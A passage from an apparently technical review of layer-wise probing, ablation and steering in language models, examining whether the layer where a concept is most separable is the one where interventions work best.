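The prediction about vocabulary assumed that separation would rise to one peak and then decline. Curves with several peaks have no single decline to test, so Henry looked instead at the change from the last peak to the last layer. Across 476 combinations of model and concept, the mean decay ratio was 0.848, which suggests that about 85% of the separation at the last peak remains at the last layer. The decline tended to be larger when more layers followed the peak, though the correlation was modest (−0.27).

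Separability also fell before the last layer in Wu and Wei's sweep, probably because the last layers prepare the next token. Henry's data weakly support a more specific version of this explanation, that concepts lose more separation when their words are close together in the output vocabulary. The correlation was only 0.17, and it was computed as if measurements from the same model were independent.

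The fall also varies by concept. Credibility in GPT-2-XL peaks at layer 45 of 48, which leaves few later layers for a decline. Someone with access only to a model's final activations needs to know the size of this fall, which cannot be inferred from the best layer's number.

### Two peaks in larger models

An informal report on an online forum describes double peaks in much larger models. The author trained classifiers and regressions on each layer's activations for short texts such as "An apple". In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, properties of single objects were easiest to read at layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects, such as how closely related people consider them, peaked at layers 8 to 12, and four-word analogies peaked at layers 10 to 15.

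In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, separability for the relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and at layers 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token, did not. Similar peaks across several tasks in two independently trained models are hard to explain by chance.

However, the double peak was clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLPs, before the model adds them to the residual stream. A layer may add little information about a relation while the stream still carries what earlier layers added, so a dip in separability in these outputs does not necessarily mean that the relation becomes harder for later layers to read.

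The report also supports Henry's segment count only weakly. He found several peaks in models with at most 14 billion parameters, while the forum experiments showed no double peak in the 3-billion-parameter model. The two sets of experiments used different concepts and measures, and his detector counts much smaller rises.

A follow-up experiment suggests one explanation for the larger peaks. The author added about 100 words of filler after the original text and read the activation at the end of the filler. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, information about the original items became easier to read between the two peaks and was easiest to read around layer 35. Early layers may process nearby words, and later layers may bring in information from further back. The author leaves the question open, and the experiment does not explain why the original short texts produce a dip.

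### Stages, a mixed label or noise?

Several peaks could mean that the model processes a concept in stages. They could also arise because the label combines different concepts, the sample is noisy, or the measure responds to something other than separability.

Noise is the easiest explanation to test. A researcher can bootstrap the texts and record, for each draw, how far the valley lies below the lower of the two peaks. If the valley disappears in many draws, there is little reason to believe in the second peak. New texts provide a harder test. All of Henry's original pairs came from one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When he repeated the analysis on four models with pairs from 14 generators, the order of the broad categories held, but peak depths shifted by a median of about 9.4 percentage points, or three layers in a 32-layer model.

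A researcher can check whether a dip in S(ℓ) comes from the measure itself by plotting held-out probe accuracy beside it. If accuracy stays level where S dips, the spread within the classes may have grown in directions that do not matter to the probe. The held-out test has to be hard enough for a drop in accuracy to show.

A label that covers two kinds of sentence could produce two real peaks even if each kind has only one. For example, some sentences about causation contain "because", while others describe a cause without any such word. If the first kind is most separable in early layers and the second in late layers, the combined curve may have a peak for each. Plotting a curve for each kind would reveal this, since each curve would have only one peak.

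The labels in Henry's data give some reason for concern. When 31 human raters checked the expanded set of pairs, they judged 14 of the 17 concepts to be mostly sound, but only 66% of the rated pairs were clean. None of the ten rated pairs for moral valence was clean. They contrasted moral with immoral texts, but the label was supposed to distinguish texts with moral content from texts without it. A probe can separate such pairs perfectly, so high accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

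Showing that the two peaks mark separate stages requires evidence that both occur for the same sentences and reflect different processing. Henry tested whether early peaks reflect individual words by comparing the concept directions with the embeddings of related words. The similarity was about 0.02 at both early and late peaks, not higher at the early ones as predicted. An early stage based on words is still possible, because the first few layers may already have changed how the model represents words. The directions at the two peaks also differ, but a gradual change through the layers could produce this difference too.

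A better test would use texts whose individual words do not reveal the label. Leung's combination of sentiment and negation met this condition for a linear probe on averaged embeddings. For causation in OPT-2.7B, both classes could use the same words, arranged differently to change which event caused the other. If the peak at layer 4 disappeared and the one at layer 23 remained, the early peak would probably reflect vocabulary. If both remained, the next step would be to remove the early signal and check whether the later peak still forms.

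## Does a concept keep the same direction from layer to layer?

Probes at two layers can be equally accurate even if the concept's direction differs between the layers. Suppose that true and false statements differ only in the first number of the activation vector at layer 10, and only in the second number at layer 20. A probe trained at either layer would separate them perfectly there, but the layer-10 probe would do no better than chance at layer 20. A separability curve does not show whether the direction changes, or whether a monitor trained at one layer would work at another, because each point on the curve comes from a newly trained probe.

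### Testing each probe at every layer

The direct test is to train a probe at one layer and score it at all the others. Transformers make this easy because all layers add to the same residual stream. The vectors have the same number of coordinates at every depth, so the weights of a layer-10 probe also fit the activations at layer 20. The test has three steps:

1. Train one probe per layer, as in an ordinary sweep.
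2. Score every probe on held-out texts at every layer.
3. Put the scores in a matrix, with a row for each training layer and a column for each test layer.

The diagonal of this matrix is the ordinary separability curve. A 32-layer model gives 1,024 scores, but computing them requires only the 32 probes and the saved activations from a normal sweep.

The method comes from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, described it for recordings of brain activity, with moments in time in place of layers, and called it temporal generalization. In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds followed by a fifth that either matched or differed. Classifiers could distinguish the two cases using recordings from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound. But each classifier worked only briefly, so the brain must have passed through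 a series of different activity patterns.

King and Dehaene also simulated several kinds of brain activity. A single lasting pattern, a chain of different patterns and a pattern that returns later all produced the same curve on the diagonal, but their matrices looked different. Applied to layers, the main shapes would mean the following:

| Shape in the matrix | Meaning for a concept's direction |
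|---|---|
| A square block of high scores | One direction works throughout a range of layers |
| High scores only near the diagonal | The direction keeps changing, so each probe works only on nearby layers |
| A separate patch of high scores off the diagonal | An earlier direction becomes useful again later |
| Scores below chance | The direction still carries the label, but with the opposite sign |

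*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* summarizes such a matrix with two durations: how long the average classifier remains accurate and how long the information can be decoded. The same comparison can be made across layers. If a concept can be decoded at 20 layers but the average probe works at only five of them, the concept's direction must change considerably across those 20 layers.

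King and Dehaene recommend scoring the classifiers by AUROC because a transferred classifier may put every example in the same class. This can easily happen between layers, since the norm of the activations often grows with depth while the probe's threshold stays fixed. They also warn that noise makes the matrix asymmetric. A classifier trained on clean data and tested on noisy data tends to do better than the reverse, even if the underlying pattern is the same.

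### Transfer in language models

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to three language models adapted to Greek. Greek marks grammatical roles with case endings, so a speaker can say the equivalent of "saw Anna the dog" and mean that Anna saw the dog. Using 128 sentences, they trained probes to tell verb-subject order from the usual subject-verb order inside a relative clause. The probes did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. Between about layers 5 and 19, a probe trained at one layer also worked at many others.

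A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together scored below chance on early layers. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode the word order in the direction of the usual order, rather than simply losing it. They emphasize that the late probe classified 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. But the probe put almost everything in that class, including 98.0% of the sentences that did have the usual order. A complete reversal would have mislabelled both kinds of sentence. The 99.3% therefore mostly reflects a misplaced cut-off, the problem King and Dehaene's advice is meant to avoid.

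The AUROC is better evidence of a reversal, since it does not depend on the cut-off. The probe weights also changed sign around layer 22, and the larger set of 1,024 sentences and the other two models gave the same overall pattern. However, these probes use only four summary statistics per layer (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations), not the full activation vectors. The reversal therefore concerns how word order relates to the overall distribution of the activations, and a direction in the residual stream could behave differently. Zacharopoulos and colleagues have published their activations, so it should be possible to repeat the test on the full vectors without rerunning the models.

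### Measuring the angle

Researchers can also compare the directions themselves, using cosine similarity. For unit vectors u and v, this is u · v, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 means two directions are related.

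Two directions can both work well even if the cosine between them is well below 1. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorization, compares the difference-of-means direction with a trained probe's direction at each layer of a 28-layer model. Both had an AUROC above 0.99 at every layer, but the cosine between them averaged 0.85, an angle of about 32 degrees. Because changing the method can change the direction this much within a single layer, comparisons between layers should use the same method throughout.

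Henry became interested in how directions change while following up the predictions about segments that had failed. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, he estimates a difference-of-means direction at every layer, using the same contrastive pairs each time, and follows it through each segment of the separability curve. A map of one segment contains:

- the sequence of directions from the segment's first layer to its last;
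- the entry-exit cosine, which compares the first direction with the last;
- the "settled direction", which is the direction at the segment's last layer;
- the handoff layer, which is the next layer after the segment, or the model's last layer if the segment ends there.

The handoff layer is normally the first layer where one can test the settled direction on activations not used to estimate it. Despite the name "settled direction", the procedure does not check whether the direction has settled. It sets the boundary entirely by the height of the separability curve. Henry also takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal of direction would count as no change.

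He computed entry-exit cosines for 493 concept-model pairs, from 29 models and 17 concepts. The mean was 0.285, and 91.5% of the pairs were below 0.5. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. To see how much of the difference could be sampling error, he split the texts in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had a mean cosine of 0.970.

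The comparison between 0.285 and 0.970 is not quite fair, because Henry measured the baseline only at peak layers, where the classes are furthest apart. Directions are noisier at the start of a segment. The first segment starts at the model's first layer, where the last token has had only one attention step to gather information from the rest of the text.

One can calculate how noisy the entry direction would have to be to explain the whole gap. If the errors at the two layers are independent,

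measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeated estimates at the entry and exit layers. Suppose that r₂ is 0.970 and the true direction never changes. The measured cosine would then fall to 0.285 only if r₁ were about 0.08, meaning that two estimates of the entry direction had almost nothing in common. That may be the case for some concepts at the first layer, but it is unlikely to be typical. With r₁ at 0.5, the true cosine would be about 0.41, which is still a large change.

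Wider segments tend to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53) because more layers can change the direction. In 113 of the 493 pairs, a single segment covers the whole network, so the cosine compares the first layer with the last. A detector that cut the curves into smaller pieces would report higher cosines for the same models. The largest change between neighbouring layers is a better measure because it hardly depends on width (correlation −0.07). The cosine across that step was 0.62 on average, so some single layers shift the direction substantially.

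### What a 73-degree change means

A cosine of 0.285 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Layers add to the residual stream, and this can change the direction of the difference between the classes without removing anything. *Geometric Evolution Maps* calls the change a rotation, which could mislead by suggesting that the concept has left its old direction.

Suppose that the difference between the class averages at an early layer is a vector a of length 1. Later layers leave a as it is and add a vector b at right angles to it, 3.4 times as long. The new difference, a + b, has length

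√(1² + 3.4²) ≈ 3.5

and its cosine with a is 1/3.5, or about 0.285. The measured direction has turned by 73 degrees, but the original difference is still there at full length.

The entry-exit cosine cannot distinguish this from a real rotation, in which the difference keeps its length and turns by 73 degrees. Transfer between the two layers can. Suppose that the classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction at both layers, and that their averages are 4 apart at the early layer. A direction along which the averages are D apart then has an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the difference-of-means directions, this gives:

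| | Early direction at early layer | Early direction at late layer | Late direction at early layer | Late direction at late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early difference kept, new one added | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 1.000 |
| Difference rotated | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.998 |

If the early difference is still present at the late layer, the early direction works just as well there, because the averages are still 4 apart along it. If the difference has rotated, the averages are only 4 × 0.285 = 1.14 apart along that direction. The late direction does equally badly at the early layer in both cases, so testing it there cannot by itself show that later layers have overwritten anything.

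In real activations, later layers may add unrelated variation along the early direction, which would lower its score even if the difference between the class averages stayed the same. They may also cancel part of that difference and add something new. Scoring the early direction at later layers would still be a useful addition to the maps, and it needs only saved activations. Henry's cosines alone show that the direction between the class averages changes, but not that the early direction stops separating the classes.

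### Does the direction settle?

Henry's case for the handoff layer is that the peak lies inside the segment, where the direction is still changing. If so, the direction should change little after the segment ends. *Geometric Evolution Maps* checks this over one step by comparing the settled direction with the direction at the handoff layer. The mean cosine over 1,091 segments was 0.906. But 493 of those segments end at the model's last layer, where the two directions are the same and the cosine is always 1. For the other 598, the mean was 0.828, an angle of about 34 degrees.

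That is slower than the change within segments, where the average step has a cosine of about 0.7, but a direction that turns 34 degrees in one layer has hardly settled. The change would probably slow with depth anyway, because the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. Consistent with this, the cosine at the boundary rose from 0.814 for a concept's first segment to 0.905 for its fourth, excluding segments that end at the last layer. The paper does not measure whether the settled direction persists to the model's output.

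The choice of handoff layer is not very stable either. Henry chose it separately from each half of the texts for 134 concept-model pairs from eight models, and the two halves gave the same layer for only 55.2% of the pairs.

### Is the handoff layer better than the peak?

To compare the two layers, Henry used directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a direction u:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

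He applied the ablation at one layer in every segment at once, either at the handoff layers or at the peaks, and measured how much of the separation between the classes remained at the model's last layer. Ablation at the handoff layers removed more of the separation than ablation at the peaks in 341 of the 493 pairs (69.2%).

This result does not yet show that the handoff layers are special, because they are almost always deeper than the peaks. After a later ablation, the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the difference before the measurement at the end. Henry therefore compared the handoff layers with control layers at similar depths, and the outcome depended on how he did the matching:

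| Handoff layers compared with | Pairs in which the handoff layers removed more separation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The peak of each segment | 341 of 493 | 69.2% |
| One control layer per concept | 361 of 382 | 94.5% |
| One control layer per segment, matched in depth | 263 of 493 | 53.3% |

Henry has withdrawn the claim, made in the first version of the paper, that a result like the 94.5% confirmed that settling matters. That version compared ablating an average of 2.57 handoff layers, at an average relative depth of 0.64, with ablating a single control layer at 0.36. When both sides had the same number of layers at similar depths, the handoff layers did no better than chance (p = 0.456). Henry now attributes the advantage over the peaks mainly to depth.

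There may still be a small advantage. Leaving out four models with known measurement problems raises the share from 53.3% to 61.2%. But Henry ran two statistical tests on each of four sets of models, and only one of the eight results was significant at the usual 5% level. With that many tests, one such result is not surprising.

The matched control tests the exact boundary better than it tests settling in general, because each control layer is the nearest one available. It is often right next to the handoff layer, where the direction may be much the same. But in 453 of the 493 pairs, at least one control layer came from inside a segment, where the direction is supposed to still be changing. The handoff layers did better in only 54.5% of those pairs.

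A less strict test compares the handoff layers with layers chosen at random from the whole network. Henry ran this test on 13 models, and the handoff layers did better in 169 of 221 concept-model pairs (76.5%). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and the smallest GPT-2, they did better for only 6 of the 17 concepts in each model. The overall advantage does not contradict the result of the matched control, because the random layers were not matched in depth.

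The choice between the peak and handoff layers seems to matter even less if the goal is only to read a concept. Henry scored directions from both layers on held-out texts in six of the models. The average difference in AUROC was 0.0055 with difference-of-means directions and practically zero with a related method, and neither differed reliably from zero.

### When the direction itself is uncertain

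All these comparisons assume that there are enough texts to estimate the direction well. That assumption can fail even when a probe detects the concept accurately, as in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. *Geometric Evolution Maps* cites results from a companion paper in which probes trained on half of the text pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, depending on the concept. But the difference-of-means directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 to 0.90, compared with at least 0.96 in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-3B. Henry repeated the check at peak layers and found an average cosine similarity of 0.760.

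The companion paper attributes this to how the text pairs differ from one another. In Gemma-2-2B, the differences between the two texts of a pair vary along many more axes than in other models, so their average takes longer to stabilize. The effect of the sample size follows from a short calculation. An estimated class difference is the true difference plus a sampling error, whose squared length shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n pairs. In a high-dimensional space, the errors of two independent samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true difference, so the expected cosine between the two estimates is about

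cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n)

where c is the squared length of the error from a single pair, divided by the squared length of the true difference. The companion paper fitted a median c of about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. With 125 pairs in each half, the formula gives 0.72 for Gemma and 0.97 for GPT-2, close to what Henry measured at the peaks. To reach 0.95, a typical concept would need about 930 pairs in Gemma and 63 in GPT-2. Henry used 250 for every model.

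A badly estimated direction also undermines ablation. Removing it from Gemma-2-2B left a new probe's score at about 0.95, while the same operation on GPT-2 lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma, probes could still read the concept from other directions. The handoff layers beat the peaks in only 15 of 34 pairs in the two Gemma-2 models, but if ablation barely affects the concept, this is weak evidence about which layer is better. Henry earlier attributed Gemma-2's unusual results to its alternating local and global attention but has since withdrawn that explanation.

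Noisy estimates do not always produce a low entry-exit cosine. Gemma-2-2B's was 0.372, above the average for all models. One possible reason is that Henry used the same texts at every layer, so quirks of those texts can push both directions the same way. He recommends splitting the texts in half and comparing the two estimates before applying his method to a new model. A comparison of two layers needs this check at both, since a direction that is stable at the peak may still be mostly noise at the start of the segment.

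## Is the layer where a concept is easiest to read the layer that matters to the output?

The layer where a concept is easiest to read is not reliably the layer that matters to the output. A probe reads activations without changing them, so it cannot show whether later layers use what it finds. To test that, researchers must alter the activations at a layer and see how the output changes. Several studies from 2026 used both probes and interventions on the same models. Layers that separate a concept well are often good places to intervene, but the best layer for reading can be more than ten layers away from the best layer for intervening.

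### Three ways to alter a layer

Directional ablation, the method behind Henry's handoff tests, removes an activation's component along a concept's direction u. Every text's activation is then 0 along u, so later layers can't use that direction to distinguish the classes. If the output changes as expected from losing the concept, some later computation depended on that component.

Steering adds a vector v to the activation h, with a number α that sets the strength:

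h′ = h + α v

A change in the output shows that later layers respond to v when it is added. The model may still not use v in normal operation, and a large α can create activations unlike any the model produces on its own.

Activation patching needs no direction. The researcher runs the model on two texts, such as a true statement and a false one, and copies an activation from the first run into the second at the same layer and token position. The effect is the share of the difference in output that the copy restores:

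effect = (patched output − output for the false text) / (output for the true text − output for the false text)

The output here is a single number, such as the probability of a particular next token. An effect of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model now responds as it did to the true statement.

The layer with the largest effect depends heavily on how much the researcher copies. Copying the vectors of all tokens gives an effect of 1 at every layer, because the later layers have nothing else to compute from. Copying only the last token's vector must give an effect of 1 at the last layer, because that vector alone determines the next token. A patching curve that rises towards the output may therefore reflect the transformer's architecture more than the concept. Patching is more informative about location when the researcher copies less, such as the output of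 one attention head.

### Why an intervention can fade

Ablating a direction may have little effect even if the model normally uses that direction. In the earlier example, later layers add a perpendicular difference of length 3.4 to a class difference of length 1. If they compute the added difference from other tokens, ablating the original one at the early layer shortens the final distance between the classes only from 3.54 to 3.4, or 4%. Later layers can also rebuild the ablated part from other directions in the same vector.

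*Stories in Space* (2026) describes a similar problem in a steering experiment. The study used layer 9 because linear probes for all its concept domains did about as well there as at any layer. Adding the probe weights at one layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the intervention worked where the researchers applied it, but its effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the effect last to the output.

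The study suggests that the model repairs itself, with later layers cancelling the change. Alternatively, the added vector could still be in the residual stream, but along a direction that the later probes hardly read. Each later layer has its own probe, and a concept's direction can change a lot with depth. Applying the original layer-9 probe to the later layers would help distinguish the two explanations. If its score stayed shifted, the vector would still be there.

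Bajwa and Poesio also found that the effect of steering was spread over neighbouring layers. They added a direction at each layer in turn, measured the effect, and chose the five consecutive layers with the highest total. So a weak effect at one layer is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

### Two earlier warnings

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much removing that property reduced the performance of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it used from BERT's representations, and repeated this until linear classifiers could no longer predict the property. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at filling in missing words.

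*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with editing a model's weights to change a fact. In causal tracing, a form of patching, researchers add noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restore the original activations at one layer at a time to see where the right answer comes back. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed, although it had seemed natural to edit the layer that tracing picked out. Which layer the researchers edited was a far better predictor of success.

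The second result makes the phrase "the layer that matters" ambiguous, because both methods intervene on the model but favour different layers. A claim that a layer matters therefore has to name the intervention and the change in output it is supposed to produce.

### The best probing layer and the best steering layer

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the best layer for probing emotion with the best layer for steering it in three multimodal models. The best probing layer ranged from a relative depth of 0.29 to the last layer, while the best steering layer stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. In MiniCPM, probing worked best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19.

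The study proposes that steering works only at a layer where the concept is already readable enough and enough layers remain to amplify the change. This is plausible, and it would explain why a probe that does best at the last layer doesn't show where to steer. But the evidence is thin. The researchers fitted the rule's two thresholds separately for each model to match its steering peak. The rule gave the right layer for Qwen2.5-Omni but still put MiniCPM's peak nine layers too early.

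Speech models give equally mixed results. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy at each layer with the largest benefit from steering there:

| Model and attribute of the speaker | Best probing layer | Best steering layer | Rank correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex or gender | 9 | 23 | 0.00 |
| HuBERT, age | 13 | 12 | 0.64 |

The steering vectors in both rows come from class averages. With the probe's weights as the vector, the correlation for Whisper was −0.29, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). The study took the best result over several steering strengths at each layer, which adds some noise and may weaken the correlations. That alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 14 layers in one model and one layer in the other.

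The most favourable evidence for using separability to choose a steering layer comes from *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026). The study steered three language models on multiple-choice questions about several behaviours. It ranked the layers by d′, a standard measure of how far apart two classes lie relative to their spread, and compared the top-ranked layers with a full search:

| Layers tried | Steering runs | Median share of the best layer's gain | Median accuracy lost |
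|---|---|---|---|
| Highest d′ | 5 | 83% | 0.04 |
| Three highest d′ | 15 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Full search | 110 | 100% | 0 |

In Gemma-2-9B, steering accuracy rose and fell with d′ from layer to layer, so the ranking seems informative. A high share alone wouldn't show this, because it is easy to reach if steering works about equally well at most layers. The ranking worked least well for hallucination in all three models.

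This way of reporting is also more useful than the gap between the best probing layer and the best steering layer, because practitioners want to know how much worse steering works at the layer the probe picked. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* chose the best layer on one part of the held-out data and scored it on another. This changed the layer chosen for sentiment in LLaMA, but layers 14 and 16 differed by only 0.002 in AUROC. If probe scores differ that little between layers, the best probing layer can be far from the best steering layer by chance.

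Separable layers may be good for steering because they give a more accurate steering vector, whether or not the model does anything special with the concept there. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple separation statistics predicted how well steering worked across several model families and datasets. In synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true direction of each feature, good separation went with a more accurate estimate of that direction. The study covers only one steering method and is correlational, so a third factor could explain both good separation and successful steering.

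### Reading with the model's own output matrix

An ordinary probe learns its weights from labelled data, and the model may have no component that reads the same direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) replaces the probe with a matrix the model already has. A language model multiplies its final vector by this fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Applying the matrix to an earlier layer's vector, a technique called the logit lens, shows which tokens score highest at that layer. Billa measured how well this readout identified a concept at each layer and used the result to predict where steering would work.

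Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, the rank correlation for choosing the layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. A concept's highest readout score also predicted how well steering worked for it overall, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In a demonstration with named entities, steering at the recommended layer redirected two small models' output, while steering at the middle layer, the usual default, had no effect on either.

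The method probably works best for concepts that correspond to particular output tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite of the usual gap for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming the category a thing belongs to. These vectors could induce the task even where the logit lens could not decode the relevant information from the residual stream, so a layer with a poor readout score can still be a good place to steer. A vector added at an early layer may set the task for later layers without yet favouring any answer, and a readout in terms of output tokens would miss this.

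### Concepts that probes can read and steering cannot move

Probes can read some concepts that have no effect when used for steering. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) examined six dimensions of a model's internal state, including how expert the model takes its audience to be. Probes could decode this dimension almost perfectly, but steering along it had no effect. The study suggests that the residual stream may accumulate by-products that no later layer uses.

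*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar failure in a Gemma model. The study concerns the realization effect, in which people take different risks after a settled loss than after one that exists only on paper. A linear readout identified the relevant condition, but steering did not control the model's numerical answers. The study leaves open whether the failure is specific to numerical answers, to the realization effect or to Gemma.

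Failed steering is weaker evidence than successful steering, because the layer, strength or direction may have been wrong. The direction is especially doubtful when it comes from a probe's weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a published truth probe and split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Changing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. When they also considered how the features activated, the figure was 17.6%. The probe's direction contained useful information, but selecting features by alignment alone led to the wrong ones.

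The kind of probe also affects how closely the layers where a concept is easiest to read match the layers where it most influences the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model of text and images. A probe on the full vector distinguished two tasks with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer because the tasks used different words, so its accuracy didn't indicate where to intervene. A probe restricted to the single axis used for the intervention was informative only in the first half of the network, at layers 0 to 15. Its accuracy reached 1.000 at layer 5, where intervening also had the largest effect.

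For Chameleon, a narrower probe reduced the search to 16 layers but did not single out layer 5. It would not have helped with part of BAGEL, another model in the study, where the readable information was concentrated in certain layers but intervening along the single axis had no effect.

### Does it matter where in a segment one intervenes?

One of Henry's failed predictions was that the middle of a concept allocation zone would be the best place to remove a concept. He defined "best" as the most suppression of the concept relative to the damage ablation did to the model's other outputs. Most of the evidence against the prediction comes from his companion evaluation of 28 models, whose results he summarises in his other two papers.

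In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, a concept's direction persisted through the layers after the segment, so ablation suppressed the concept about equally well in all of them. Ablating in late layers did the least damage to other abilities, so the best place to ablate was after the segment. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. Henry calls the first pattern redundant encoding and the second sparse encoding.

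This division is tentative. The first group consists of older models and the second of newer ones, so other design differences could explain it. Henry also has not shown that a separability curve can predict which pattern a new model will follow. The Gemma results are hard to use because the estimated directions in Gemma-2 are so unreliable. Activation patching, which does not need a direction, recovered the concept there almost completely.

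### Weak segments and distant layers

The companion evaluation tested whether the "gentle" segments, those with the lowest scores, are more than noise by removing the concept's direction at these segments and at layers more than three away from any peak. It counted an ablation as effective if it reduced the separation between the classes by at least 20 percentage points. Ablation was effective at 98% of the gentle segments and 28% of the distant layers.

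The size of the contrast depends on the threshold. The segments passed about 1.7 times as often as the distant layers at 5 points, and about 20 times as often at 50 points. A ratio of 1.7 means that up to 59% of the distant layers could have passed the 5-point threshold. Removing a concept's direction has some effect at many layers, but large effects are much more common near peaks.

A segment's score is a poor guide to how much effect ablating it will have. Henry reports that ablation did almost nothing in some shallow segments with higher scores, but reduced separation by about 30% in some deeper segments with lower scores. The highest score alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to choose a layer for an intervention.

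*Geometric Evolution Maps* also tests whether it matters which direction is removed. Across 472 concept-model pairs, removing the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every pair, removing the concept's direction had a larger effect than removing any of the ten random directions. This shows that removing just any direction would not have had the same effect, but random directions are a weak control. They are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and with 4,096 dimensions they capture on average only 0.02% of its squared length. Removing another concept's direction would be a stricter comparison.

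The 66.3% also leaves out pairs in which ablation did not reduce separation. Most of these come from the two smallest GPT-2 models, where ablation at the handoff layers increased the final separation for 12 of the 17 concepts in one model and 10 in the other. No other model showed this, and Henry has no established explanation for it.

### Removing a concept at several layers

If a concept has several segments, removing it from all of them should presumably work better than removing it from one. Henry tested this on three models. For each concept with more than one segment, he tried every possible combination of handoff layers, the layers just after each segment, and measured the separation that remained at the model's last layer:

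| Model | Concepts with several segments | Mean advantage of all sites over the best single site | Concepts for which all sites did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 15 | −0.103 | 0 |
| GPT-2-XL | 11 | −0.089 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | +0.061 | 13 |

In two of the three models, ablating more layers removed less of the concept. One possible reason is that Henry estimated all the directions in the intact model. Ablating an early layer changes the activations that reach later layers, so the directions estimated for those layers may no longer match the concept. Henry has not yet tested this by re-estimating each direction after the earlier ablations. In the third model, ablating more layers removed more of the concept, but one such model is too few to tell why it differs.

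The deepest site was the best single choice for 40 of the 42 concepts. Depth alone could explain this, just as it largely explained the handoff layers' advantage over the peaks.

Ablating only the shallower sites also reduced separation at the deepest one for 37 of the 42 concepts. The segments therefore do not seem to be fully independent copies of the concept, although this result does not show that each one builds on the last.

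### The circularity in these tests

Most of Henry's ablation results measure separation between the classes inside the model, and this creates a problem that he concedes. Let D be the difference between the two class averages at some layer, so that the difference-of-means direction is u = D/‖D‖. Ablating u at that layer turns the difference into

D − (D · u) u = D − ‖D‖ u = 0

Removing the difference between two groups' average activations at a layer reduces their separation there to zero, even if the texts were divided into groups at random. A drop at the ablated layer is therefore no evidence that the model uses the concept. Only the reduction that persists to the last layer is informative, because later layers could have restored the difference.

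Comparing peaks with distant layers adds a bias, because Henry's method picks the peaks for their high separation. Ablation should remove more at the peaks than at layers where the classes were never far apart, which probably explains part of the gap between 98% and 28%.

Henry gives one example that avoids the second problem. For temporal order in Pythia-1.4B, he compared each of two segments with its own intact state, and ablation reduced separation by 46.5% in the shallow segment and 77.5% in the deep one. But he still measured the separation defined by the removed direction, and the effect was again larger in the deeper segment.

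Measuring the model's output avoids the circularity. The companion evaluation includes a small pilot that ablated one layer at a time and measured the effect on next-token predictions. In 27 of the 28 models, the effect was specific to the concept's direction, so these directions influence what the model writes. But ablation at the peak layers did no better than ablation at matched control layers. A pilot could easily miss a small advantage, but so far Henry has no behavioural evidence that the peak of the separability curve is a better place to intervene than other layers. He has designed a larger behavioural experiment but has not yet run it at scale.

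## What do methods that use several layers add?

Reporting only the peak of a layer sweep discards most of its measurements. Researchers can instead summarise the whole curve in one number, usually to describe where a concept forms, or train one classifier on several layers at once, usually to predict a label more accurately. A method that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the other.

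### Mixing weights and the expected layer

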